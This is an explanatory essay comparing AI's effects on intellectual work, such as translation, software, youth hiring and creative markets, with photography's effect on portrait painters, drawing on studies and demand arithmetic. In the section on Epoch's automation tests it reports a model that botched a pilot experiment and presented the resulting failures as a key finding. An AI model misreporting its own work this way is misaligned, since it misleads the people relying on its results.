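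The strongest sign that AI is involved is that youth employment fell most in occupations where people mainly hand tasks over to it. Anthropic classifies requests to Claude by whether the user hands over a task or works on it with the model. In occupations where people mainly work with the model, youth employment did not fall in the same way, and the employment of workers over 40 rose slightly. A general slump in office work would not obviously produce that pattern.

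Brynjolfsson and colleagues present these findings as description, not proof of cause, and their own checks give reasons for caution. Exposed occupations employ many more graduates, and when they compared occupations with similar shares of graduates, the gap between the most and least exposed groups shrank from 18 to 9 per cent. If the pandemic damaged young graduates' prospects for some unrelated reason, the smaller figure is the better guide. But if AI is good at the kind of knowledge that universities teach, adjusting for education removes part of the effect they were trying to measure.

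Another reason is that ADP's clients tend to be larger than other firms and to employ more people in exposed jobs. Between 2022 and 2024 the gap between the most and least exposed young workers was about 13 per cent in the ADP data but only about 2 per cent in a large official survey, too small to distinguish from zero. The two sources nearly agree on professional, information and financial services, with gaps of 23 and 21 per cent. They disagree mainly about education, health and public administration, where the survey found young people's employment growing faster in exposed jobs. So the decline looks real in professional, information and financial services, but the 19 per cent figure should not be applied to the whole country.

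Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a 2026 Census Bureau paper by Tucker that found a similar pattern by age and industry in government records, also driven by reduced hiring. They also cite a study of unemployment claims in California that found suggestive evidence of more layoffs among graduates in exposed jobs. If that holds up, established workers may not be as safe as the payroll data suggest.

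### Near-zero effects in Denmark

People often contrast the American findings with a Danish study that first circulated as *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* and whose latest version is *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026). Humlum and Vestergaard worked with Statistics Denmark to invite 115,000 people in 11 exposed occupations, including journalists, software developers, lawyers, teachers and office clerks, to answer a survey in late 2024. About 25,000 people from 7,000 workplaces responded, and the researchers linked their answers to official records of their pay and hours.

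Humlum and Vestergaard compared how earnings changed after November 2022 for workers who used chatbots and workers who did not, since users may have been more ambitious or better paid to begin with. Users did earn more, but the whole difference was there before ChatGPT. The study rules out an average effect since then of more than 2 per cent in either direction on earnings or hours. The result was the same for people who used chatbots every day and for those who said they saved more than an hour a day. When asked directly, 97.7 per cent of users said AI had not affected their pay.

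Work did change inside these jobs. Most users who saved time spent it on other tasks, and some had new tasks, such as checking what a chatbot had written. Teachers reported having to detect homework written by AI, and a tenth of those who had never used a chatbot said AI had given them extra work. Users were also somewhat more likely to have changed occupation, usually to a better-paid one.

The two studies agree more about young workers than their reputations suggest. Early-career employment in several exposed occupations also fell in Denmark. But the share of young workers did not fall more at workplaces that encouraged staff to use chatbots than at other workplaces. Even at the upper end of the statistical uncertainty, adoption at these workplaces could account for less than a quarter of the national decline.

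This is good evidence against the simple story that a firm buys AI and stops hiring juniors, but weaker evidence that AI was not responsible. An employer may freeze recruitment before adopting AI because it expects AI to do the work next year. A firm can also lose business to a competitor that uses AI. Similarly, if London portraitists in 1850 were losing sitters to photographic studios, those who owned a camera might have suffered as much as those who did not, and comparing the two groups would have shown that owning a camera made no difference.

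Humlum and Vestergaard anticipate this objection. They argue that adopters can harm non-adopters only if the adopters' own fortunes change, for instance by growing at their rivals' expense, and they found no such growth. They also note that 99.5 per cent of non-users said AI had not affected their earnings. This is a reasonable answer for salaried employees in Denmark up to the end of 2024. But the survey covered only people working in one of the 11 occupations in mid-2024, so it missed anyone who had already left the field for good. The pay records also stop in December 2024, two months before Claude Code appeared.

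### Why the results differ

Much of the apparent conflict arises because the studies measured different things. A post-editor's fee is the price of one task, while Bessen's figure of 2.5 million developers counts people in an occupation, which can grow even as the price of one of its tasks collapses. The Financial Times newsletter adds that it matters which task the machine takes. Experienced developers lost the routine work of typing out code, which left them more time to decide what to build. Translators lost the interesting work of figuring out how to say something in another language and kept the checking.

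The Danish and American findings also concern different groups of people. The Danish survey covered people in work, most of whom had been hired before chatbots were much use, whereas the American gap is almost entirely in hiring. An employer who needs less work done can leave a vacancy open, which costs less and causes less trouble than dismissing someone. Both findings could therefore be true of the same office, where a 45-year-old accountant's salary has not changed but no new trainee has been hired.

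An agency that wants to pay a freelance translator 70 per cent less can offer the new rate on the next job, but few employers could cut their staff's pay that way. Most miniaturists were in the same position as freelancers. Most of the best data on AI's effects on work come from employees' payroll and tax records, so they are least informative about freelancers, whose working lives most resemble a miniaturist's.

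Interest rates are the main alternative to AI as an explanation for the fall in youth hiring. A policy brief from SIEPR, an economics institute at Stanford University, calls the timing of the fall "somewhat surprising", because AI could do so little in 2022. The Federal Reserve began raising rates that March, eight months before ChatGPT's release, and two recent papers found that hiring in occupations exposed to AI started to fall between those dates. Companies had also hired too many people during the pandemic, and remote work may have made it less worthwhile to hire beginners, who learn more slowly when their colleagues are at home.

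Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, replied that interest rates affect employment in general but do not explain well why the decline is among beginners. In the August update, adjusting for how sensitive each occupation is to interest rates left the gap almost unchanged, at 17.8 per cent instead of 17.9. The test is imperfect, because its measure of sensitivity comes from the years before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods, such as construction. The gap for young workers also kept widening after rates stopped rising and then fell, which is more persuasive evidence.

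Pandemic hiring explains part of the fall but probably not most of it. The most exposed occupations did unusually well in 2020, and since that peak, young workers in them have lost about 30 percentage points relative to those in the least exposed. About 13 of those points were lost by November 2022, which returned exposed jobs to their pre-pandemic position, and the other 17 were lost afterwards. Interest rates and over-hiring may well have started the decline, but something else seems to have kept it going. AI is the most obvious candidate, though remote work and lost schooling could also be contributing.

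### Today's miniaturists and oil painters

The table sets these occupations beside the portrait trade.

| Trade | Output | Price | Number of people | Income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portraits after 1839 | Many times higher | Down by about nine-tenths | Far more photographers, far fewer miniaturists | Mostly unrecorded |
| Stock images | Up 136%; without AI, down 15% | Fixed by the platform | Active artists up 47%; without AI, down 29% | Sales without AI down 28% |
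| Translation | Almost certainly higher | Down 50–70% in reported cases | US share of jobs down almost 20% from its peak | Below the US average |
| Freelance writing | Unknown | Unknown | Early signs of fewer jobs | Unknown |
| Software | Up about 9% a year | Falling | Developers up by over 400,000 | Little change in base pay |
| Exposed office jobs, ages 22–25 | Not measured | Not measured | 19% below less exposed jobs | Little change in base pay |

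Freelance translators look most like the miniaturists. They sell a single service by the piece, a machine now does most of it, and they are paid less to finish what the machine has made. Artists who sell stock images made without AI are in a similar position, but because the platform fixes the price, they have so far lost sales instead of taking lower fees. In both trades customers are getting more than before, as portrait sitters did in the 1850s.

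Experienced software developers have fared more like the oil painters. Demand for them has held up as AI has improved, but for a different reason. Painters like Meissonier hardly competed with the camera, whereas developers use AI all day. They are closer to the portraitists who finished life-sized canvases over enlarged photographs, and whose living depended on customers still wanting what they added.

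Some young people must have given up the idea of becoming miniaturists in the 1850s, but nobody counted them, and many could have joined a photographic studio instead. Today's payroll data show that firms hired fewer 23-year-olds for jobs exposed to AI, such as customer service and junior software development, but not what the people who were not hired did instead. The loss is small if most of them found equally good work elsewhere. But if they missed the years in which a beginner becomes an expert, their careers could suffer for decades, and employers may later run short of experienced staff.

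The figures for commissioned illustrators and freelance writers are too poor to support either comparison. Salaried journalists, lawyers and accountants look secure in the Danish data, but those data are two years old, and the period may be too short to tell. The American payroll series ends three years and seven months after ChatGPT's launch. The equivalent date for photography, counting from when Daguerre's process became public, is March 1843. Beard and Talbot still controlled photography in London then, and most of the city's miniaturists were probably still at work.

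## Why work grew after the camera, and whether it would after AI

By Vidal's figures, one photographer in Marseille in the 1850s sold as many portraits a year as 24 successful miniaturists could have painted. Yet the city soon had about ten times as many people making portraits as before. Hopes that AI will create more intellectual work than it destroys are often based on cases like this, so it matters why portrait work grew and what would have to be true for intellectual work to grow in the same way.

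### The arithmetic of Marseille

The number of people who make a product equals the quantity they make multiplied by the labour per unit. A machine cuts the labour per unit, so employment grows only if the quantity rises by a larger factor than output per worker.

Marseille's five miniaturists together made at most 250 portraits a year, and the fifty photographers who followed made about 60,000, so output rose at least 240-fold. Output per worker rose about 24-fold, from 50 portraits a year to 1,200. Employment rose tenfold because total output grew by ten times the factor that output per worker did.

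People bought so many more portraits largely because a photograph cost about a tenth as much as a painting. The price elasticity of demand measures how strongly the quantity bought responds to price. When it is above 1, total spending rises as the price falls. If the lower price explains the whole 240-fold increase in Marseille, the elasticity was about 2.4, because 240 is roughly 10 to the power 2.4.

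That figure is rough and probably too high. A photograph was not only cheaper than a miniature but also quicker and more exact, so some customers would have switched even at the same price. Freund, in the chapter reprinted by The Charnel-House, attributes the demand for portraits to a rising middle class that wanted to show off its new status, and there would have been more such customers in the 1850s even without the camera. The number of miniaturists had also been falling for some time before 1850. If Marseille had twenty in 1839, together painting 1,000 portraits a year, output rose only 60-fold, the elasticity was about 1.8, and employment rose two and a half times.

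Vidal counted photographers but not their assistants, which understates the growth in employment. If each studio employed two other people, 150 people were making portraits, thirty times as many as before, and output per worker rose only eightfold. It seems safe to say that employment grew, but the size of the increase is uncertain.

Demand could not have kept responding this strongly to price for long. If the price had fallen as far as the labour per portrait, to a twenty-fourth of its original level instead of a tenth, an elasticity of 2.4 would imply sales of about 480,000 portraits a year, or more than two for every inhabitant of Marseille.

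### When people keep a share of the job

The same reasoning applies to any job that a machine partly takes over. Suppose each unit needs only a share *s* of the human labour it needed before, and the price falls in proportion. With a constant elasticity of demand *e*, the quantity sold is multiplied by *s* to the power −*e*. Employment is quantity times labour per unit, so it is multiplied by *s* to the power (1 − *e*).

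If people keep a tenth of the work and the elasticity is 2, customers buy a hundred times as much and employment rises tenfold. If the elasticity is 0.5, they buy only about three times as much, and employment falls to about a third of what it was. If the elasticity is 1, employment stays the same.

When *s* is zero, nobody is needed to make the product, however much of it people buy. But at an elasticity of 2, employment under the formula keeps growing as *s* shrinks, reaching a hundredfold when people do one per cent of the work, and then drops to nothing when *s* reaches zero. This happens because the formula has the price falling to zero along with the labour. In practice someone has to pay for the machine, so the price can't fall that far. The last column of the table adds a machine cost equal to 5 per cent of the original price.

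| Human share of the original work | Employment, elasticity 0.5 | Employment, elasticity 2 | Employment, elasticity 2, with machine cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (before the machine) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 50% | 0.7 | 2 | 1.7 |
| 10% | 0.3 | 10 | 4.4 |
| 5% | 0.2 | 20 | 5 |
| 1% | 0.1 | 100 | 2.8 |
| 0.1% | 0.03 | 1,000 | 0.4 |
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the machine cost included, employment rises to five times its old level and then falls. Once the machine accounts for most of the price, removing the remaining human labour barely makes the product cheaper, so it attracts few new customers to offset the lost work. With a more expensive machine, employment peaks sooner and at a lower level. If the machine cost is a fifth of the product's original price, employment never rises more than 25 per cent, and it is a fifth below its starting level by the time people do 5 per cent of the work.

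An occupation may grow for years while a machine takes over more of its work, so employment growth so far is not evidence that the growth will continue. American software is the nearest current example of such a period of growth. Output has grown by about 9 per cent a year and output per developer by about 6 per cent, which allows the number of developers to grow by about 3 per cent a year.

Employment can also fall because customers have enough of a product. James Bessen, who counted those developers, reports in *Toil and Technology* (2015) that nineteenth-century machines took over 98 per cent of the labour needed to weave a yard of cloth, yet the number of weavers grew. People who owned very few clothes bought more when cloth became cheap. Once most people had plenty, further price cuts sold little extra cloth, and textile jobs in rich countries began to disappear.

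So the elasticity of demand for intellectual work depends on how much of it people are going without. Most families in 1840 had no portrait at all. Many people today have never been able to afford a lawyer, and many small businesses use software that fits them badly because a custom program would cost too much. Demand in these fields could grow a great deal. But a company that must have its accounts audited once a year will not order a second audit just because the first was cheap, and readers have only so many hours for novels. Nobody has good estimates of these elasticities for price falls as large as the one in Marseille.

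For work to grow, the price also has to fall. Marseille's photographers had about fifty competitors, which put pressure on them to cut prices. If a firm uses AI to do the same work with a tenth of the labour but keeps charging the old fee, it attracts no new customers, and its employment falls to a tenth however sensitive demand is to price.

Even where employment rises, the formula gives only the number of jobs, not who gets them or what they pay. Most of Marseille's photographers cannot have been former miniaturists, since there were at most five of those. If the work left for people is easy to learn, more of them can compete for it, which holds down wages. That seems to be happening to translators who now correct machine output.

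### New tasks

Greater demand for the old product is only one way a machine can create work. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo describe another in *Automation and New Tasks* (2019). They treat production as a set of tasks, each done by people or machines. Automation moves some tasks to machines, which reduces demand for labour. It also makes production cheaper, and the savings raise demand for the tasks people still do, in the same industry or elsewhere. But the savings may be too small to make up for the loss, especially when the machine is only slightly cheaper than the workers it replaces. Acemoglu and Restrepo think demand for labour has kept up over the long run mainly because people invented new tasks that humans did better than machines.

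Their estimates for the United States suggest that new tasks roughly balanced automation in the four decades after the Second World War. From the late 1980s, automation sped up and new tasks arrived more slowly. In their account, the two need not balance.

Photography fits the account well. Victorian studios employed operators, printers and colourists, and manufacturers employed people to build cameras and coat plates. Later, newspapers hired photographers to go to places where they would not have sent a painter. These jobs did not exist in 1838, and a camera could not do any of them on its own.

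That last condition is the doubtful one for AI, because a system that takes over an old task may take over the new ones too. The usual example of a new task is checking the AI's work. In October 2026, Hale reported in *AI agents are great at writing new code* that people could not review code as fast as AI agents produced it, and that review had become the next bottleneck. A shortage of reviewers helps people who can review code, but it also gives companies a reason to automate reviewing.

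At OpenAI, AI has already created a new task for people and then learned to do most of it. A training run is the long computation that produces a new model, and someone has to watch it for faults. Hardly anyone did this for a living fifteen years ago. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents do well at this task but fail at 75 per cent of complex jobs that involve writing the code that runs finished models. AI therefore learned most of the new task sooner than it learned some of the older work of writing software.

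Economists argue that people would still have work to do even if AI were better than them at everything. Computing power would be limited, so AI's owners would do best to use it where AI's advantage was greatest and leave the rest to people. This principle, called comparative advantage, is a sound reason to expect some work to remain, but it is a much weaker guide to what that work would pay. If a machine can draft a contract for five dollars, a client who doesn't mind who drafts it will pay a person no more than five dollars.

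### A machine that does many tasks

Someone had to take the camera to whatever it photographed. For the first fifty years that person usually also had to prepare a plate, judge the exposure and develop the result. As long as customers needed an operator, *s* could not fall to zero. And because the camera did only one kind of work, a miniaturist who lost his sitters could look for work in almost any other trade, including some connected to photography.

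AI can do a much wider range of work than the camera. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) tested new models on 206 tasks in 11 fields, including law, finance, biology, chip design and materials science. A lawyer who retrained as a financial analyst would find the same systems there. Performance varies by field, though. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall but did badly at software engineering. Kan and colleagues also point out that many tasks are already not worth the price of the best models, so that price can protect a job even when a model is able to do it.

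The best-documented case of AI taking over advanced intellectual work is AI research itself, because the companies that build the systems measure their own staff's use of them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives figures for research tasks that researchers gave its agents and that would take a person two to four hours. The agents finished an estimated 46 per cent of these without human help in October, compared with 23 per cent in March. They needed more help with longer work. Kahn's *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (2026) reports that a person stepped in during more than half of the agents' successful tasks of four to eight hours.

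Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) was more cautious. It found no significant acceleration of Google's AI research as a whole, and said that people remained involved even where AI had automated parts of it. AI wrote most of Google's production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes.

Neither percentage measures *s*. The 46 per cent covers only tasks that researchers chose to hand over, presumably the ones they thought an agent might manage, so the share of all their work that agents finish alone must be lower. People were involved in 88 per cent of changes, but their share of the labour could be far lower. A programmer who types two sentences of guidance and reads the result counts as involved, but may have done a small fraction of the work the change once took.

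Google DeepMind's own chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, has since been less cautious. In a late November interview, he called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps scientists design, train and debug its successors, a major factor in the lab's progress, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). This is hard to reconcile with the report's finding a month earlier of no significant acceleration. The report deserves more weight for the period it covers because it rests on measurements, while the head of a lab has an interest in making its progress sound impressive.

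### Work that is nearly good enough

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, has tried to measure how close models are to replacing its own employees. Its staff gave models tasks from their daily work, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and graded the results by the standards they apply to one another. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in October the two best models met 65 per cent of those standards on average.

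Even so, people may have had more than 35 per cent of the work left to do. Hong and colleagues say that if an employee had submitted any of these pieces of work, Epoch would have rejected it or sent it back for revision. One model ran a pilot experiment and set a limit so low that 22 per cent of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. Someone had to know enough to notice the mistake, and finding such errors can take as long as doing the job from scratch.

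The models improved quickly. By November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) had tested six models, including two new ones. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent, up from its predecessor's 65 per cent in October. No model met the employee standard on any task, but two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as a contractor would.

AI can fall just short of the standard on a task for some time and then meet it quite suddenly. Epoch dropped basic chart-making from its tests because the October version of Claude usually got it right the first time. The group now partly automates that step in its daily work. Until the charts were good enough, a person had to check and repair each one, so the model may have saved little labour. Most of that work has since disappeared.

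If other offices are like Epoch's, the human share of a job will shrink one task at a time. The need for people today would then be a poor guide to whether they will be needed next year. This gradual change also helps explain why employment has so far changed less than AI's test scores have.

### Who sets the pace

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, who study AI and its place in society, think the speed of AI's effects will depend more on organisations than on capability. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), they accept that AI is transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they argue that people and institutions have to change before a new capability changes an economy. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on work that can be checked automatically, such as a mathematical proof, and on open-ended work, such as a business strategy.

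The evidence from the laboratories partly supports them. Companies that build AI should be the quickest to use it, yet Google found that more AI-written code had not made its research faster overall. Slow reviewing holds back other companies too. A hospital or a tax office, with its legal duties and old computer systems, will probably take longer still.

METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times (Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026). METR thought AI was probably responsible for most of the speed-up. Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence its evaluators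 found most informative, and that much of it could be read in more than one way.

Kapoor and his co-authors are probably right about large employers in the next few years, but two things could weaken their argument. A new firm can organise itself around AI from the start and take customers from established firms that are still adapting. Some customers can also do without a supplier. A small shop owner who would once have paid a copywriter can ask a chatbot to write her leaflet without having to reform any institution.

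Slow change would still be much easier on the people now at work than fast change. If 3 per cent of an occupation retired each year and nobody replaced them, it would halve in about 23 years without any dismissals. The people harmed would be the young who could not get in, which is the pattern in the American payroll data. Halving the same occupation in five years would require dismissing many people in mid-career.

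The speed at which a technology improves also affects whether new tasks can support careers. A young man who learned to take photographs in 1855 had more than thirty years before ordinary families could easily take their own. OpenAI's agents doubled their success rate on two-to-four-hour research tasks in seven months. Someone who spends two years learning a task that AI cannot yet do may find that AI can do it by the time they finish, in which case the task would never have supported a career.

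### Who owns the machine

After the English patents ended, a photographer could own everything he needed for his trade. He had to buy plates and chemicals, but many makers sold them, so he could keep most of what his customers paid beyond those costs, or spend it on rent and wages. Growing demand for portraits therefore provided income for thousands of small businesses.

People who use AI mostly rent it from a few companies that own the models and data centres. The example with a machine cost of 5 per cent shows how this could affect incomes. When workers do a tenth of the original work, customers spend nearly seven times as much as before, and two-thirds of that goes to workers. When workers do one per cent, customers spend about seventeen times as much as before, but only a sixth goes to workers. Between the first case and the second, total spending more than doubles, while workers' total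 income falls by more than a third.

The rest does not have to become profit. The companies must pay for chips and electricity, and if they compete hard, customers get most of the benefit through lower prices. Models that anyone can download also limit what the owners can charge, as NovelAI's leaked image generator did. An owner makes large profits only if its system is clearly better than the free ones, or if customers cannot easily leave.

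For now, the leading laboratories spend money on AI in addition to what they spend on staff. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day in October, at list prices. Over 250 working days that would be $600,000, more than most professionals earn in a year. Udinmwen reports that the heaviest users reach $23,000 a day. OpenAI presumably pays for this because it makes good researchers more productive, which should also let them ask for higher salaries. They would have much less bargaining power if AI agents could do the work without them.

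Ownership also affects demand elsewhere in the economy. Marseille's photographers presumably spent most of their takings in Marseille, on food, rent and studio assistants, which gave other people work. Shareholders may spend or invest their income in ways that employ fewer people, or people in another country. Governments can change this through taxes or by owning part of the business. The history of the camera offers no evidence about which policy would work, because ownership of photography was widely spread in the decades when the trade grew.

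### What happened to the photographers

Photography began to depend less on professionals in the 1880s. Pritchard identifies three periods when new technology released pent-up demand. The first was led by commercial portrait photographers in the early 1850s, the second by amateurs in the 1870s, and the third by "snapshotters", who wanted pictures without learning photography, in the 1890s. Dry plates, which manufacturers coated in advance, had already relieved amateurs of most of the chemistry before the Kodak camera of 1888 removed almost all of it. Kodak's customers took a hundred pictures and sent the camera to the company, which developed the film, printed the pictures and loaded a new roll.

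The number of photographs rose enormously, but customers now took them themselves, unpaid. In the terms of the formula, output rose and the professional's share of the work on each snapshot fell to zero. The paid jobs were now in factories and shops. By about 1900 Kodak's works at Harrow, outside London, had printing galleries, a room for washing prints and another for retouching negatives, and high-street chemists sold cameras and film. A studio photographer could perhaps find work at Harrow, but as an employee of the company that had enabled his customers to take their own photographs.

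Studios survived the spread of amateur snapshots for a long time. Most snapshots took no business from them, because they were of picnics and babies that nobody would have paid a professional to photograph. People still wanted someone reliable for a wedding or a formal portrait. Advertising, fashion and news also gave photographers new customers.

Camera phones then removed the cost of film and printing, and gave a decent camera to people who might otherwise have hired a photographer. In May 2013 the *Chicago Sun-Times* dismissed all 28 of its staff photographers and trained its reporters to take pictures with iPhones. The paper still published photographs, but reporters it already employed took them.

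Image generators can also remove the need for a camera. Alvin Greis, a photographer working in Finland, argues in Fstoppers' *How Photographers Made Themselves Replaceable* that product photography, once the most technical branch of the trade, has largely gone to people who build photorealistic models on a computer. A client who can show a virtual toaster from any angle in perfect light does not need a studio. Greis writes that this market "didn't collapse; it quietly moved elsewhere", but that does not help photographers who did not move with it. He gives no figures, and his claim that weddings might be next is a guess.

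Some of his readers disagreed. One wrote that AI could not replace a bride and groom walking down the aisle. Another replied that AI could already turn a few phone snapshots of the wedding into professional-quality pictures. If so, the couple would still need someone there to take the snapshots, but any guest with a phone could take them.

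## Whether cultural value can support intellectual work

When J. P. Morgan bought his Raphaels, cheap photographs already showed what they looked like, but he wanted the paintings themselves. Photographers have since matched painters in colour and size, and collectors still pay for paintings. If intellectual workers have something similar to sell, they could keep earning a living even when AI produces good proofs and reports for almost nothing.

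### Originals and copies

In a 1930s essay on art and mechanical reproduction, the German critic Walter Benjamin gave the best-known account of what a copy lacks. A painting exists in one place at a time, ages, and passes from owner to owner. Even a perfect copy has none of that history. Benjamin used the word "aura" for the authority a unique object gets from its history, and he thought mass reproduction was destroying it. A photographer can make any number of prints from one negative, so Benjamin saw no sense in asking which print was authentic.

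Reproduction does not seem to have hurt the prices of famous paintings. The critic John Berger, who borrowed much from Benjamin, argued in the 1970s that people now prize an original partly because it is the original of so many reproductions. Dealers in photographs have created some scarcity by selling prints in small numbered editions.

In *Languages of Art* (1968), the American philosopher Nelson Goodman called an art autographic if even the most exact copy does not count as the work, and allographic if every correct copy does. Painting is autographic and literature is allographic. A paperback with the right words in the right order is as genuine a copy of a novel as the author's manuscript. The difference depends on notation. Spelling determines which features a copy of a text must share, so the paper and handwriting don't matter. Painting has no such notation, so any brushstroke might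 matter, and the only way to establish that a painting is genuine is to find out who made it and when.

Proofs, programs and reports are allographic. A library may pay well for a famous mathematician's manuscript, but people who need the theorem can use any correct copy. They also have little reason to care whether a person or a machine wrote the proof, as long as it is right. Illustrators who deliver digital files are in much the same position as people who write proofs, although earlier illustrators might have sold the original drawing.

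But Goodman's distinction is about what counts as the work, and buyers may want something else. Painted miniatures were unique objects too, and the trade still did not survive. Benjamin thought that aura last survived in early photographic portraits, which people kept to remember absent or dead relatives. If he was right, families valued a portrait for the person it showed, and could accept a photograph without missing the painter. An artist can earn a living from originals only if customers care who made them.

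People who buy text may care mostly about what it does for them. Karim (2026, *Artificial Aesthetics*) asked 117 people to rate answers from four unnamed language models and to bid real money for access to them. Participants had consistent preferences about style, but those who found an answer more attractive did not bid significantly more for it. A study this small could easily miss a modest premium, and it included no human writing.

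### Signatures, performances and trusted advice

Some intellectual workers sell something that a copy lacks. A company that hires an auditor needs an opinion signed by a firm that investors can hold responsible. The same words without the signature are useless to it. A signed opinion resembles an autographic work in that its value depends on who issued it. But the law creates most of that value and could change. The signature also protects only part of the work. If AI checks the accounts and a partner reads the result and signs, the firm still needs the partner but may not need the juniors who used to do the checking.

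Readers also look for well-known novelists and columnists by name, which helps those writers sell their work. This does little for beginners, whose names readers don't yet know.

Live performance protects people whose audiences come to see them. Pianists still give concerts a century after good recordings became available. But the cinema musicians who lost their jobs to soundtracks were also live performers, and their audiences had come for the film. A lecturer or a barrister may be able to hold an audience, but people don't pay to watch accountants work.

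Advice from a trusted person is the most promising exception for ordinary workers. A woman going through a divorce may want a lawyer who knows her circumstances, keeps her secrets and will answer for mistakes. One famous novelist can supply millions of readers, but one lawyer can know only so many clients well, so this kind of work can support many people. But someone who cannot afford a lawyer will compare a chatbot with having no advice, and if its advice proves sound, she may come to trust it.

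The remaining possibility is that customers will pay extra simply because a person did the work. Researchers have tested this in experiments.

### What people pay for a human label

Most of these experiments show everyone the same work, but tell some people that a person made it and others that AI did. Alwin de Rooij's meta-analysis, *Bias against artificial intelligence in visual art*, pooled 191 results on pictures from experiments published between 2017 and 2024. An AI label moderately lowered people's opinion of a picture's meaning and creativity, and slightly lowered their opinion of its beauty and colours. Dolan (2026) reports in *Bias against AI art is so deep it changes how viewers perceive* that the effect was weaker among younger people, and weaker in laboratories and galleries than online. De Rooij compares the bias to the early suspicion of photography and thinks it may pass.

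In 16 experiments with 27,491 people, Manav Raj, Justin Berg and Rob Seamans found that participants rated stories and poems lower if they believed AI had written them. According to Dolan's *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* (2026), the researchers varied the genre and instructions and tried flattering descriptions of the AI, but nothing reliably removed the penalty. Participants judged stories just as harshly when they believed a person had written them with AI as a tool.

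People can rate a work or promise to pay for it without spending any money. In the survey *Struggle Premium* (2026), 72.9 per cent of respondents said they would pay more for human-made creative work. In *AI Bias for Creative Writing* (2025), Abel and Johnson tested whether people act on such promises. They gave 654 Americans the first part of a short story that GPT-4 had written in the style of Jason Brown. Half of the participants believed that Brown had written it, and the researchers told the other half that ChatGPT had.

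Participants then stated the most they would give up from a 50-cent bonus to read the ending, and how many minutes of typing they would do for it. The researchers drew a price at random, and anyone who had offered at least that much paid the drawn price. Under this rule nobody gains by overstating or understating what the ending is worth to them.

The AI label lowered the story's ratings by 0.28 standard deviations, a fairly small but clear difference. It had almost no effect on how much money or typing time people offered in order to read the ending. Average offers of money differed by 0.2 cents, or 1.1 per cent, and offers of time by 1.7 per cent. Even among the 37 per cent who said they would pay more for human writing, offers hardly depended on the label. However, the readers were already halfway through the story and may have wanted to know how it ended, whoever had written it.

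In *Creative destruction*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) set up a small market in computer games, with 1,025 participants across three studies. Some participants designed games by giving instructions to an AI coding agent. A language model also designed games on its own, sending one message to the same agent with no chance to test the result. Consumers then offered real money to play a game for at least a minute instead of a plainer version. In the first study, they offered an average of 47 cents for the AI's games and 37 cents for people's. Games by professionals from creative industries also did worse than the AI's, although the professionals had expected their games to beat the AI's by 17 cents.

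Telling consumers who had designed each game made no clear difference. Across the studies, the AI's games led by 6.8 cents when consumers did not know and by 6.0 cents when they did, a change that could easily be due to chance. Most consumers remembered afterwards what they had been told, so they had not overlooked it.

This is good evidence against a premium for human taste in cheap games, but not against every premium for human work. In the first study, the label described the designer as a participant "who worked with an AI". Raj, Berg and Seamans found that readers penalised that kind of collaboration as heavily as work by AI alone. If players do the same, both kinds of game that Conlon and Schwardmann compared carried the penalty, and a game made entirely by hand might have done better.

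The amounts of money were also tiny, the makers were strangers, and nobody else saw what participants chose. Abel and Johnson point out that people may pay more for human work when others can see them do it. A painting on a drawing-room wall shows visitors its owner's taste and wealth, unlike the end of a short story read alone on a screen. But customers on the stock-image platform bought AI pictures despite the labels.

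Outside experiments, most work carries no reliable label. In *Beauty Is Human*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) analysed an online test in which 11,123 readers of a blog tried to tell 26 AI-generated pictures from 24 by human artists. The typical reader got 60 per cent right, when guessing would give about 50. Readers were 22.1 percentage points more likely to believe that a person had made a picture if it was their favourite, after adjusting for how human it looked to other readers and how often they answered "human". The gap was almost the same whether a person or AI had made the favourite.

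Even among respondents with the lowest opinion of AI art, 47 per cent chose an AI picture as their favourite, and 80 per cent of those believed a person had made it. The organiser had left out AI images with obvious faults, so AI pictures were harder to spot than in everyday life. But the result suggests that when labels are missing, people who want to support human artists will often pay someone who used a generator.

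People express a preference for human work, but it hasn't yet affected what they pay in these experiments. It probably matters more at the top of the art market than for illustrators who draw for websites, who don't have a famous artist's reputation to rely on. Anny Shaw, writing for Art Basel in July 2026, argues that the market has long valued scarcity, authorship and reputation, and may value them more as generated images multiply. She also warns that the money could go to technology companies and a handful of famous artists.

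### What mathematicians think mathematics is for

Mathematics is a hard test of whether cultural value can support intellectual work, because AI now proves major theorems and a theorem has no original to sell. In Quanta Magazine's *Mathematical Beauty, Truth and Proof in the Age of AI* (2025), Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto imagined a language model that could prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, and explain the proof to him. He said this would hurt his ego but that he would happily learn the proof. The hypothesis was proved using AI in November 2026.

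Like Litt, many mathematicians say they want to understand why things are true. David Bessis, who left academic mathematics to found a machine-learning company, argues for this view in *The fall of the theorem economy*. He says the hardest part of his best work was finding the right definitions. Once he had those, one of his favourite theorems took only a few pages to prove. Mathematicians rewarded proving theorems because theorems were easy to check, and because for most of history nobody could prove a hard one without new ideas. Theorems were a proxy for understanding, and AI has made that proxy unreliable by producing proofs that nobody understands.

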